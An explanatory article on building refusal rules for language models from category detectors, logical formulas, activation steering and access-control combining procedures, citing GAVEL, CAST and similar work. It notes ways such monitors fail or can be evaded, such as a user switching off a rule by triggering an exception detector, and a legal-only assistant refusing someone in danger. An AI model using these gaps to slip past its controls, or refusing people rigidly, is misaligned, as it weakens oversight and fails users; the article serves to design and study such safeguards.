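# Conditional behaviour rules for language models built from combined category detectors

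## What a conditional behaviour rule consists of

A conditional behaviour rule consists of a condition on a piece of text and an action that a system takes when the text meets that condition. Such rules can limit what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will do for its users. The company or person running the service may want the model to refuse hate speech and adult content, or may want a legal assistant to refuse requests unrelated to law. The condition refers to categories of content, and software has to estimate, sometimes wrongly, whether a text belongs to each one.

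Under the rule "refuse unless the question is about law", the system refuses questions that are not about law and answers those that are. Suppose a learned function gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like a legal question, and the operator counts anything above 0.5 as legal. A tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit because the paint has faded?" The question scores 0.93, so the system answers. Then a homeowner asks, "The roots of my neighbour's oak have cracked my patio. Who pays?" This is also a legal question, about liability between neighbours, but most of its words are about gardening, and it scores 0.31, so the system refuses.

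The rule's wording was fine in both cases. A rule fires on what the software detects, whether or not the detection is correct, and detection errors cause most of the problems with these rules.

### The parts of a rule

In this example, "legal" can mean either the category of questions that a person would class as being about law, or the output of a detector, the learned function that estimates the category. Some cases are borderline, such as whether help with a tax return counts as legal advice, and people have to settle these by writing a definition. Even when the definition is clear, the detector can still misclassify the oak tree question as gardening.

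The threshold, 0.5 here, turns the detector's score into a yes or a no. The condition is a formula over those yes-or-no results, in this case just "not legal". The action is what the system does when the formula is true, which can be to refuse, to intervene inside the model to change its behaviour, or to send the request to a person or another model. The default is what the system does when no detector returns a yes. A rule against hate speech answers by default, while the legal-only rule refuses, so a single low score was enough for the system to refuse the homeowner's request.

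An operator who notices this refusal could lower the threshold to 0.3, train the detector on more disputes between neighbours, or pass cases with borderline scores to a human. Each option changes a different part of the rule and leaves the formula unchanged.

Some evidence supports keeping the formula outside the detector. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that are supposed to judge a case against a written rule. Deleting the rule, shuffling it or swapping in a rule from another field hardly changed their accuracy. The paper's own detector had a 0.952 chance of ranking a random violation as worse than a random compliant case when it had the right rule, and a 0.955 chance when it had no rule. It seems to have learned to detect general signs of wrongdoing. Another detector, which does take a policy as input, cited the right clause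 91 to 95% of the time, but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with its permissive opposite. A detector for "legal question" has a simpler task because it has no rule to read. The "not" is in the formula, and ordinary code applies it the same way every time.

### And, or, not

Three operators build a condition from verdicts. "And" (∧) gives yes when both verdicts are yes. "Or" (∨) gives yes when one or both are yes. "Not" (¬) reverses a single verdict. Below, L is the verdict "legal" and H is the verdict "hate speech".

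| L | H | L ∧ H | L ∨ H | ¬L | H ∨ ¬L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The last column is a refusal condition that a legal service might use, under which the model refuses hate speech and anything off topic. The model is free to answer only in the second row. Each further category doubles the number of rows, and the formula fixes an outcome for every row, including combinations that its writer never thought about.

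The operators are exact, so the outcome can differ from what the formula specifies only when a verdict in the first two columns is wrong.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the legal assistant receives 1,000 prompts, and lawyers sort them into 200 that are about law and 800 that are not. The detector then sorts the same prompts.

| | Detector: legal | Detector: not legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
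| About law | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not about law | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The true positive rate is the share of texts in the category that the detector flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the category that the detector flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%.

The rule refuses when the verdict is "not legal", so it refuses 780 prompts, 20 of them wrongly. It answers the other 220, of which 40 are off topic. Because the rule refuses when the detector does not fire, a miss causes a wrongful refusal, and a false positive causes an answer that the operator did not want. The number of each error also depends on how many prompts are about law. If only 20 of the 1,000 were, the same detector would let through 18 legal questions and 49 others. Most of the assistant's answers would then be off topic, even though the detector's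 miss rate and false-positive rate had not changed.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A common way to choose it is to cap the false positive rate and measure how much the detector still catches. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a hacking misuse detector so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. A second language model that read the text under the same cap caught 72.7%. This detector enforces one fixed policy without a formula. When a formula combines several detectors, their separate error rates do not determine how often the rule is wrong, because the detectors may make mistakes on the same prompts.

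### Hidden states, layers and steering

Some detectors read the text. Others, including the hacking detector above, read numbers from inside the model while it runs.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the result of its processing with its input, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so one can think of a hidden state as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers have found that many recognisable concepts and behaviours, including refusal, correspond roughly to directions in such a space.

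That makes it possible to push. A steering vector is a direction that an operator adds to the hidden states as the model runs:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the hidden state, v the steering vector and α the strength of the push. To get a vector for refusal, researchers compare hidden states from texts in which the model begins to refuse with those from texts in which it begins to comply. An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large can make the output incoherent. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the method usually needs less data than retraining, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to run.

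On its own, though, a refusal vector makes the model more likely to refuse everything, including a request for two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

h′ = h + f(h)·α·v

The function f is 1 or 0, depending on how closely the hidden state lines up with a condition vector. This second direction stands for a category of prompt, and researchers extract it from contrasting examples. If the similarity passes a threshold, f is 1 and the push goes ahead. For "or", f is 1 when either of two similarities passes its own threshold. For "not", the comparison changes from "greater than" to "less than". One sample rule was "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse", though restricting a model to legal questions worked less well than restricting it to hate speech.

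With a simpler rule, to refuse harmful prompts of any kind, the small model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3% without the method. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. These rates measure the whole system, so they don't show whether the model answered the remaining harmful prompts because the detector did not trigger or because the steering failed to produce a refusal.

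That paper described programming refusal, and its models are now old. Later methods kept the switch but varied it; *GAPS* (2026) describes several that use small trained detectors to trigger or scale the steering. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) focused on the formula instead. They defined 23 fine-grained categories, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "payment tools", trained a detector to recognise them in hidden activity, and combined its verdicts into rules using "and", "or" and "not". Their rule for tax scams is "threaten ∧ taxation". In most of their experiments, a category counted as present once it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, so the rule could fire even if the two appeared at different points. When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, substitute a scripted reply or steer the model, but the experiments tested only the detection. *Visual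 Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) has since applied the same idea to images. It turns a written safety rule into a tree of "and", "or" and "not" over yes-or-no statements about the objects in a scene.

### Why write the rule as a formula at all

Instead of building detectors, an operator could put the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Whether that works depends heavily on the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to set up 21 single-purpose assistants and then tested them with off-topic questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused about 70% of the plain questions, but only 4% of those disguised as on-topic. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds while still accepting about 95% or more of legitimate questions. Stronger models have since replaced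 these. The unreliability of system prompts is therefore a fairly weak reason for an operator with access to a leading model to build detectors.

The better arguments concern what people can do with a rule that is separate from the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues borrow theirs from computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules written for tools such as Snort and YARA. An auditor can read a rule and see which part of it fired, an operator can edit it without retraining anything, and other organisations can adopt it. Their phishing rule illustrates the benefit of being able to read a rule. Its readable form covers telling someone to "grant" something, but the formula printed beside it uses the number for "provide/give", a separate category in their list. Anyone who compares the two lines can find the mismatch, while a similar error in a model's trained weights would be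 much harder to find.

A new rule needs no retraining if it combines categories that already have detectors, but a new category needs examples and a training run. A detector that reads hidden states also has to be trained separately for each model, although the rules and example texts can be reused.

The opposing view is that a capable model can read the policy as written, including its exceptions, and needs no formula. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes this case for two open models that take a policy and a text together and reason before giving a verdict. OpenAI points out that an ordinary classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy itself, and must be retrained when the policy changes. Sadhu and colleagues' results partly support this view. On their test, the answer can't be worked out from the rule or the case alone.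 A language model that had to reply in one token scored 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing. The same model scored 0.849 when it could reason step by step, though on a smaller sample of 40 groups of cases.

Reasoning is slow and expensive. *LPG* (2026) found that guard models that wrote out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower. The paper compresses the reasoning to address this, but the resulting guard is the one that barely reacted when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the clause. OpenAI reports spending as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some launches, and acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

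A model that reads only the text may also be easier to distract. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was told what to look for, it detected misuse in plain conversations as well as their rules did. When they padded the conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for one type of misuse and 15% for another, while their rules' rate stayed above 85% throughout. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is poor evidence about current models.

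A more basic objection is that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. If someone tells the legal assistant that they plan to hurt themselves tonight, the rule as written produces a refusal, because they have not asked a legal question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers training good judgment into its models to giving them strict rules, partly for this reason. It grants that rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to spot. It says they make most sense where errors are very serious, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

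An operator can use both fast detectors and a slow reasoning model in the same system, because a formula needs only a yes or a no for each category and either can provide it. OpenAI already combines the two in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers pick out content that might be relevant and the reasoning model reviews only that content. If the system acts only when both stages flag the content, the two stages form an "and".

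## Turning a written policy into a logical formula

An operator usually starts with a policy in ordinary English, which leaves open several things that a formula has to specify. For example, an operator who writes "refuse hate speech and adult content" wants the model to refuse either one, so the condition is H ∨ A. Translating the "and" literally gives H ∧ A, which catches only text that is both and lets through nearly everything the operator wanted to stop. Better detectors would not fix this, because the mistake is in the formula.

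### What "unless" means

"Unless" causes more trouble. "Refuse unless T" becomes

¬T → refuse

where T might be "the question is about law" and the arrow means "if … then". A system can break this rule in only one way, by failing to refuse when T is false. When T is true, the rule requires nothing. Many people hear a second promise in the sentence, that the system will answer when T holds. The table compares the two versions.

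| About law (T)? | System refuses? | Complies with "refuse unless T"? | Complies with "refuse unless T, and answer if T"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The rule "refuse unless T" requires a system to refuse when T is false, but doesn't require it to answer when T is true. A system that refused every prompt would therefore comply. Similarly, a nightclub with the sign "no entry unless over 18" can still turn away a drunk 40-year-old. The legal assistant answers the tenant's question about a deposit only because its operator also decided that it should answer any prompt that no rule requires it to refuse. Writing that decision down as a separate rule is safer and leaves room for further grounds for refusal, such as hate speech in a question about law.

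"Refuse H unless E" has a different logical form because its exception limits a prohibition. For example, H could be hate speech and E a moderator's request to classify a passage.

| H | E | ¬E | H ∧ ¬E (refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |

The exception for moderation work (E) matters only when the request is hate speech (H), so the formula for refusal is H ∧ ¬E. An easy mistake is to write H ∨ ¬E, which makes each condition a separate ground for refusal. That formula would refuse a request for a lasagne recipe because it isn't moderation work, even though it isn't hate speech.

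Longer sentences also leave unclear which categories an exception applies to. "Refuse hate speech and medical advice unless the user is a clinician" could mean (H ∨ M) ∧ ¬C or H ∨ (M ∧ ¬C). The two formulas differ only when a clinician asks for hate speech, which the first allows and the second refuses. The policy's author almost certainly meant the second, but we infer this from common sense, which the software lacks.

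A similar mistake is easy to make when an "or" follows the "unless". The legal assistant refused someone who planned to hurt themselves, so its operator might change the policy to "refuse unless the prompt is about law or the user is in danger". With D for danger, the formula is ¬(L ∨ D), which equals ¬L ∧ ¬D because the "or" becomes an "and" when the "not" moves inside the brackets. If the operator writes ¬L ∨ ¬D instead, the assistant will answer only people who are both in danger and asking about law.

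### Prompts that are partly about law

A user might write, "My landlord wants to evict me because of cooking smells. Is that lawful? Also, do you have a recipe for a fish curry that smells less?" Only the first question is about law, so the prompt as a whole is "about law" if that means some of it is, but not if it means all of it is.

Suppose a message contains a permitted question from someone who may be losing their home and an off-topic question about curry. If the policy requires only some of the message to be permitted, the verdict is yes ∨ no, which is yes, and the system answers both questions. If it requires all of the message to be permitted, the verdict is yes ∧ no, which is no, and the system refuses both. Even a perfect detector could produce either result, because the people who label its training examples must first choose between these readings.

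For a prohibited category, the natural choice is to count a text as a match if "some" of it belongs to the category, since one hateful paragraph makes a long letter hateful. For a permitted topic, "some" is too loose, because a user could get help with chemistry homework by putting a one-line question about parking fines in front of it. "All" prevents this but also excludes a legal question that opens with "Good morning, I hope you're well", because the greeting is not about law. A more workable definition counts only requests, so a prompt is on topic if it asks for nothing outside law. The system could also judge each request separately, answering a question about eviction and declining one about curry. Most operators would probably prefer that result, but it needs software that can split a prompt and an action that can refuse part of it.

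The same choice arises over the length of a conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues mostly counted a category as present after a single appearance, which applies the "some" reading to the whole conversation. This suits scams, which can take many turns to develop, but works badly when a rule negates the category. "Not legal" would mean "nothing legal so far", so a single legal question at the start would allow any topic afterwards. Their system can also use a shorter window of recent tokens, which would limit the problem.

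*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* turns safety rules for images into formulas. Its instructions to the translating model offer two settings for a statement about objects: "exists", where one matching object is enough for a violation, and "forall", where every matching object has to satisfy the condition. People who write policies for text could usefully make the same choice explicit.

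### Deciding what silence means

When no detector fires, the system has to answer or refuse by default. Computer security has long preferred refusal. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for "fail-safe defaults": a system should state who may have access and refuse everyone else, because mistakes are then easier to catch. Someone wrongly left off the list of permitted people will complain, and the list can be corrected. If the system instead lists the people to exclude and omits one, that person gets in and the mistake may go unnoticed.

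The standards body OASIS gives similar advice in XACML 3.0 (2013), a standard language for access-control policies. Software that follows the standard returns one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no policy matches the request, or Indeterminate when it cannot reach a decision. OASIS strongly recommends arranging policies so that a request that matches nothing ends in Deny. Many web servers allow such requests instead, which OASIS warns is dangerous because the same web address can be written in several ways, for example with codes in place of letters, and a rule that blocks only one spelling lets the others through. A request in natural language can be rephrased in far more ways, so an operator whose model answers by default depends on the detector to recognise hate speech in every dialect, misspelling and code word.

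The argument only partly applies to chatbots. Refusing by default requires a list of what is allowed, which is feasible for a legal service but not for a general assistant. Users may also not report wrongful refusals. An employee who can't open the payroll system has to tell someone, but a person whose question a chatbot refuses can close the tab. An operator who refuses by default therefore has to look for wrongful refusals.

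Both defaults treat silence as a "no". In *Negation as Failure* (1978), Keith Clark analysed programs that conclude "not P" after trying every way of proving P and failing. This step is sound if the program's information about P is complete. For example, a railway timetable lists every train, so if it shows no 14:10, there isn't one. But a "not" in the formula always means "not detected", and a detector isn't guaranteed to catch every case. When the detector missed the oak tree question, the formula treated the question as not being a legal one.

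Whether a missed detection is dangerous depends on whether the rule containing the "not" leads to a refusal or an answer. Under "if not legal, refuse", an undetected legal question is refused. Under "if legal and not about crime, answer", a question about crime is answered if the crime goes undetected. OASIS warns about the second kind of rule, using the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit record is unavailable, or the person has hidden it, the system lets them in. OASIS advises policy writers to avoid negative rules where they can, but keeps them in the language because they are sometimes very efficient.

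It also lets a policy require a piece of information to be present. If that information is missing, the result can be Indeterminate instead of a guess, with a list of what is needed so that the requesting program can try again. When a score is borderline, a chatbot could similarly ask the homeowner, "Is this about a dispute with your neighbour?"

### When two rules disagree

Rules that seem sensible separately can conflict. If a legal assistant's policy includes "refuse prompts about crime" and "answer legal questions", both rules apply to the question "What is the sentence for burglary?", and they require opposite actions.

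In access control, different departments often write policies that cover the same request, so XACML includes several named procedures for combining their results. OASIS describes three of them in its 2024 draft of version 4.0. Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does, and permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does. First-applicable checks the rules in order and uses the result of the first one that applies.

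| Prompt | Crime? | Legal? | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, crime rule first | First-applicable, legal rule first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the sentence for burglary? | yes | yes | refuse | answer | refuse | answer |
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | no | yes | answer | answer | answer | answer |
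| How long should I boil an egg? | no | no | no result | no result | no result | no result |

The choice of procedure changes the outcome only for the burglary question. The egg question shows that settling conflicts does not settle the default. XACML also has two procedures that settle both, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. *Combining algorithm*, a guide from the software vendor Axiomatics, explains that these always return either Permit or Deny. Under deny-unless-permit, the model answers the burglary question and refuses the egg question. Under permit-unless-deny, it refuses the burglary question and answers the egg question, which would be odd for a legal service.

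Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, fixes one procedure for everybody. AWS summarises it as "default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". The two rules for the legal assistant could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"answer", resource)
when { context.legal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"answer", resource)
when { context.crime };
```

Here `context.legal` and `context.crime` hold the detectors' results. Both rules match the burglary question, and according to Cedar's documentation an explicit Deny always overrides an Allow, so the assistant refuses. The operator can change this by adding `unless { context.legal }` to the second rule. In Cedar, an `unless` clause matches when its expression is false, so the prohibition now applies when crime ∧ ¬legal. Only the permission now matches the burglary question, so the assistant answers it.

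If the operator then deleted the permission, the assistant would refuse again. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a forbid rule can never produce an Allow, even with an "unless" clause. Cedar therefore separates lifting a prohibition from granting permission, a distinction that English blurs.

Fixing the order of priority also makes rules easier to add. In Cedar, a new prohibition can only reduce what the system answers, wherever it goes in the file. In a first-applicable list, a new rule's effect depends on every rule above it, so an operator with 60 rules has to read them all before inserting another.

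Changing the priority order cannot fix a badly chosen category, though. "Is it legal to pick my neighbour's lock, and how would I do it?" is about both law and crime, like the burglary question. The model answers both questions under permit-overrides, or under Cedar with the "unless" clause, and refuses both under deny-overrides. OASIS discusses a similar case, in which all vice presidents may see unpublished financial data except Joe, whose title is only ceremonial. It prefers, where possible, to define ceremonial vice presidents as a separate group rather than write an exception. The equivalent here is to replace "about crime" with "asks for help in committing a crime". The lock question is in that category and the burglary question is not, so deny-overrides now gives a sensible result for both. However, the new category is harder to detect, because the detector can no longer rely on crime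 vocabulary.

### Breaking a misuse into elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues take the idea of narrower categories much further. They recommend working from the top down. The rule writer first picks one concrete misuse, such as an automated financial phone scam, rather than a broad category like "all phone scams". The writer then defines a few elements that a person could recognise in it, such as pretending to be human, making threats and mentioning payment tools, and finally joins them into a formula. Elements that are too narrow make the rules unwieldy, while elements that are too broad cause the same false alarms as a general "cybercrime" detector.

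The 23 elements are of four kinds: seven instructions the model might give a person, such as "buy" or "click"; three tasks, such as creating content; six behaviours, such as flattery or threats; and seven topics. Nine rules combine these elements.

| Misuse | Condition |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content ∧ (click ∨ provide something ∨ personal information) |
| SQL injection (database attack) | write a database query ∧ incorrect query syntax |
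| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial ∧ (engage emotionally ∨ pose as human ∨ sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content ∧ LGBTQ+ topic ∧ (threaten ∨ hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content ∧ electoral politics |
| Racism | create content ∧ ethnoracial identity ∧ (threaten ∨ hate speech) |
| Tax scam | threaten ∧ taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally ∧ (any of the seven instructions ∨ payment tools) ∧ (build trust ∨ pose as human) |
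| Online shopping scam | personal information ∧ payment tools ∧ any of the seven instructions |

In the paper's notation, the phishing rule is c8 ∧ (c2 ∨ c6 ∨ c20). Suppose a user asks for a text message from "your bank" that tells the recipient to follow a link and unlock their account. The model is creating content (c8) that tells someone to click (c2), so the rule fires whatever the values of c6 and c20. Without the brackets, the rule would fire on any mention of personal information, because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or".

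The phishing formula also matches a shop's newsletter with the line "click here to see our spring range", because none of its four elements represents the deception involved in phishing. The rule for election propaganda matches a school essay on how voting works, and the one for shopping scams matches a real customer service agent taking a card payment. The formulas don't distinguish these cases from the harmful ones, though the trained detector may still do so for some of them.

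An exception could narrow a rule, for example "create content ∧ electoral politics ∧ ¬neutral explanation". The rule language allows "not", but none of the nine published rules uses it. With only "and" and "or", detecting another element can turn a rule on but never off, so a scammer cannot escape a rule by setting off more detectors. With the exception above, a user could disable the rule by writing a sentence that sets off the "neutral explanation" detector. If the window covers the whole conversation, the rule stays disabled. The experiments with the nine rules provide no evidence on how well exceptions work.

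### Having a model write the formula

A person can write nine rules by hand, but translating a long safety manual that way is harder, so several systems now use language models to do it. Rozenfeld and colleagues published a tool in which the operator describes a scenario to a chat agent. The tool then proposes rules and any elements missing from the existing set, and a second model checks them.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, translated laboratory safety rules into checks on a simulated robot. Their format has six slots: the kind of constraint, the substances, the actions covered, the condition to test, the severity and the response. The rule that hydrochloric acid must not mix with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) becomes, roughly,

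(pour ∨ transfer ∨ mix) ∧ container already holds an incompatible substance → block

They trained a small model on 812 examples, made by paraphrasing 203 rules. Ordinary software then rejects any output that doesn't fit the format, names an unknown substance or calls for a check that nobody has implemented.

The team tested it on rules from types of sources absent from its training data. It was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 (F1 penalises both omissions and wrong additions). It reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. A looser comparison of the wording gave 36.7, but this can still penalise equivalent conditions, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp". The system tolerates many of these errors because it uses the type of constraint to select a ready-made check, which supplies much of what the translation got wrong.

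In a separate test, Yang and colleagues scripted 70 dangerous situations. Checks built from the human annotations caught 54 of them. The other 16 needed kinds of check that the format did not include, such as tracking the heat of a reaction, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. Checks built from the trained model's translations caught 41, 13 fewer than those built from the human annotations, because of errors in translation.

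GUARDEN, the image system, builds a tree from each rule instead of filling a fixed set of slots. One model splits the rule into an operator and smaller rules, and a second model scores and criticises the split. The process repeats on each smaller rule until every piece is a single statement about the image. To evaluate the tree, the software marks each statement true if it finds the matching object, state or relation in the image, then combines the values up the tree.

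A British advertising rule on gambling shows how this works. Before October 2022, the question was whether an advertisement appealed more to children than to adults. GUARDEN's formula for that version is a plain "or" over the characters, the text and the advertisement as a whole. The later version prohibits strong appeal to under-18s however much adults like it too, with an exception if the advertiser has taken mitigating steps:

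(character appeals ∨ text appeals ∨ whole advertisement appeals) ∧ ¬mitigating steps

Suppose a casino advertisement has a cartoon mascot that appeals strongly to children, so the bracket is true. The software finds no mitigating steps, so "not mitigating steps" is also true, and the "and" gives a violation. Under the old formula, the same picture passed. Both results match the regulator's rulings. The "not" here again means "not detected", because an advertiser might, for example, restrict who sees the advertisement, which could leave no trace in the picture. Since the "not" is in a prohibition, missing such a step can only cause the formula to flag an advertisement that should pass.

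Three language models classified the paper's translation errors in advertising rules, where errors were most common, by majority vote. Vague terms such as "large", "small" or "many" accounted for 86% of them. Missing conditions made up 55% of the rest, or about 8% of the total, and other errors, including swapped operators and forgotten exceptions, made up the remaining 6% or so. If the audit is right, current models handle the logic fairly well, and the main obstacle is the policy's own wording, which only people can settle. One of the three auditors, GPT-5.4, had also written the formulas, so the audit could have missed errors that such models tend to share.

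The less common errors can still ruin a rule. The formula for undisclosed advertising lacked a condition on when it applied, and its F1 score was 1.3. Restoring the condition raised the score to 100. A similar repair raised the score for a rule on offensive content from 4.3 to 93.0.

An operator can look for gaps like these before training any detectors by writing one prompt for each truth cell (each combination of true category memberships) and asking the policy's author what should happen. Three categories need at most eight prompts. For the legal assistant, the operator would have found the burglary question early by writing a prompt for the cell "legal and about crime".

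## Building a detector for each category

Each letter in a formula stands for a detector that the operator must build or borrow. One of the simplest detectors is the condition vector, a direction in hidden-state space that Lee and colleagues use in conditional activation steering (CAST).

### Finding the direction

The operator collects two sets of prompts, one inside the category and one outside it. For "legal", the first set might include "Write three aspects of copyright law" and the second "Write three actions for a heist". The model processes each prompt, and the software averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at each layer, producing one vector per layer.

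The software then centres the points by finding μ, the midpoint between the average legal prompt and the average non-legal prompt, and subtracting it from every point. This removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being short instructions in English. Finally, principal component analysis finds the line along which the centred points are most spread out. The direction of that line, called the first principal component, is the condition vector c for that layer.

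This analysis uses the labels only to balance the two sets. It finds the largest variation in the data, whatever the cause, so if the prompts differed more in length than in topic, c might mostly measure length. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a more direct method, which subtracts the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones, so that the labels determine the direction. Lee and colleagues chose principal components because earlier work had reported good results with them. They then searched for a layer at which the direction separates the two sets.

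Averaging over all tokens suits the prompts in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which are one or two sentences long. In a ten-page letter with one hateful paragraph, that paragraph would contribute little to the average, although most policies would count the whole letter as hate speech. Lee and colleagues suggest that the last token may be more informative for longer prompts.

### Scoring a new prompt

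To score a new prompt with hidden state h, the software projects h onto c, which gives the part of h that lies along c. It then takes the cosine similarity between h and this projection. Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. The projection is

proj(h) = k·c, where k = (h·c) / (c·c)

and its cosine similarity with h is

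h·(k·c) / (|h| |k·c|) = (k / |k|) × (h·c) / (|h| |c|)

Since c·c is always positive, k has the same sign as h·c. The factor k / |k| is therefore 1 when h·c is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the product is never negative:

cos(h, proj(h)) = |h·c| / (|h| |c|) = |cos(h, c)|

The score is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it doesn't depend on the cosine's sign. For example, in two dimensions with c = (1, 0), the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with c, but both score 0.6.

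The average legal prompt and the average non-legal prompt lie at equal distances on opposite sides of μ. If the software also centred new prompts, the two averages would get the same score and the detector couldn't separate them. But the scoring formula uses h without subtracting μ, so whatever all prompts have in common stays in h. If that common part points slightly along c, one group scores a little higher and the other a little lower. The detector therefore depends on an offset that the training step removed. Either group can be the lower one, which is how prompts in the category can score lower than everything else.

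The code first applies tanh to each coordinate of the projection, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues say this makes the behaviour more predictable. Tanh barely changes small numbers, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), h and −h still get the same score.

### Searching for a threshold

A search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction ("above" or "below") and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on labelled prompts:

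F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The legal detector in the earlier example had 180 hits, 40 false alarms and 20 misses, so its F1 is 360/420, or 0.86. F1 depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the detector. With the same miss rate and false positive rate, F1 would be 0.92 if half the prompts were about law and 0.41 if only 2% were. Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in their experiment on harmful prompts. An operator who expects few prompts in a category should repeat the search on a realistic mix, or cap the false positive rate instead.

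Some of the settings they found are very different from one another:

| Model | Category | Layer | Detector says yes when the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | legal | 4 | below 0.021 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | sexual | 7 | above 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | legal | 4 | below 0.03 |
| Zephyr Beta | harmful | 2 | above 0.558 |

These numbers can't be copied to another model, and they can change between runs even on the same model. *CAST*, an online demonstration of the method by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, uses layer 7 and a threshold of 0.038 to detect legal prompts on Hermes 2 Pro, with an F1 of 0.829. Four legal prompts score between 0.030 and 0.035, and four non-legal prompts score between 0.039 and 0.042. The detector classifies all eight correctly, but a request for a short story about a dog scores only 0.0014 above the threshold.

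The demonstration code also has a setting that is easy to misread. This condition is set to "larger", which means that the threshold is larger than the score, so the detector fires on low scores. An operator who took it to mean "fire when the score is larger" would choose the opposite setting, and the model would refuse everything except legal questions.

### What the training prompts leave out

For their experiments with several categories, Lee and colleagues started from 1,300 prompts in Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chatbots. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to fit each of five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. For health advice, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being". Each rewrite had to keep the first word, the approximate length and a similar structure.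 They report using 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing, which leaves 100 unaccounted for.

To train the legal vector, they used the 700 legal prompts as positive examples and 3,500 prompts from the other four categories and the original set as negatives. They repeated each positive example five times to match the number of negatives. Because all six sets have similar sentences, a detector can't easily succeed by recognising a style of writing. Their simpler experiment lacks this protection because its harmful prompts were variations on a safety benchmark and its harmless ones came straight from Alpaca. Its vector could therefore partly reflect the difference between the two sources.

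The rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o also required each prompt to contain no aspects of the other categories. This gives clean labels but excludes overlapping prompts such as "What is the sentence for burglary?", which is about both law and crime. Crime prompts also serve as negative examples for "legal", and vice versa, so a vector trained this way may learn that a prompt about crime is less likely to be about law, which is wrong for much of criminal law. The test prompts came from the same process, so the published results don't show how the detectors handle overlaps.

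Another instruction required each prompt to fit its category "definitely and explicitly and undeniably", so the printed legal examples mention copyright law, intellectual property laws and a court ruling. The homeowner's question about oak roots and a cracked patio mentions none of these, and a detector trained on such obvious examples could easily miss it.

An operator can correct both problems by adding indirect examples and prompts that fit more than one category, such as a burglary question labelled "yes" for both law and crime. This doesn't require much extra data. Lee and colleagues found that performance levelled off fairly early as they added examples, probably because the method relies on concepts the model already represents.

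### One network for many small elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues start from narrower categories, the 23 elements of GAVEL, and train a single network to recognise them all. They use GPT-4.1 to generate 300 training texts per element. One example for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me."

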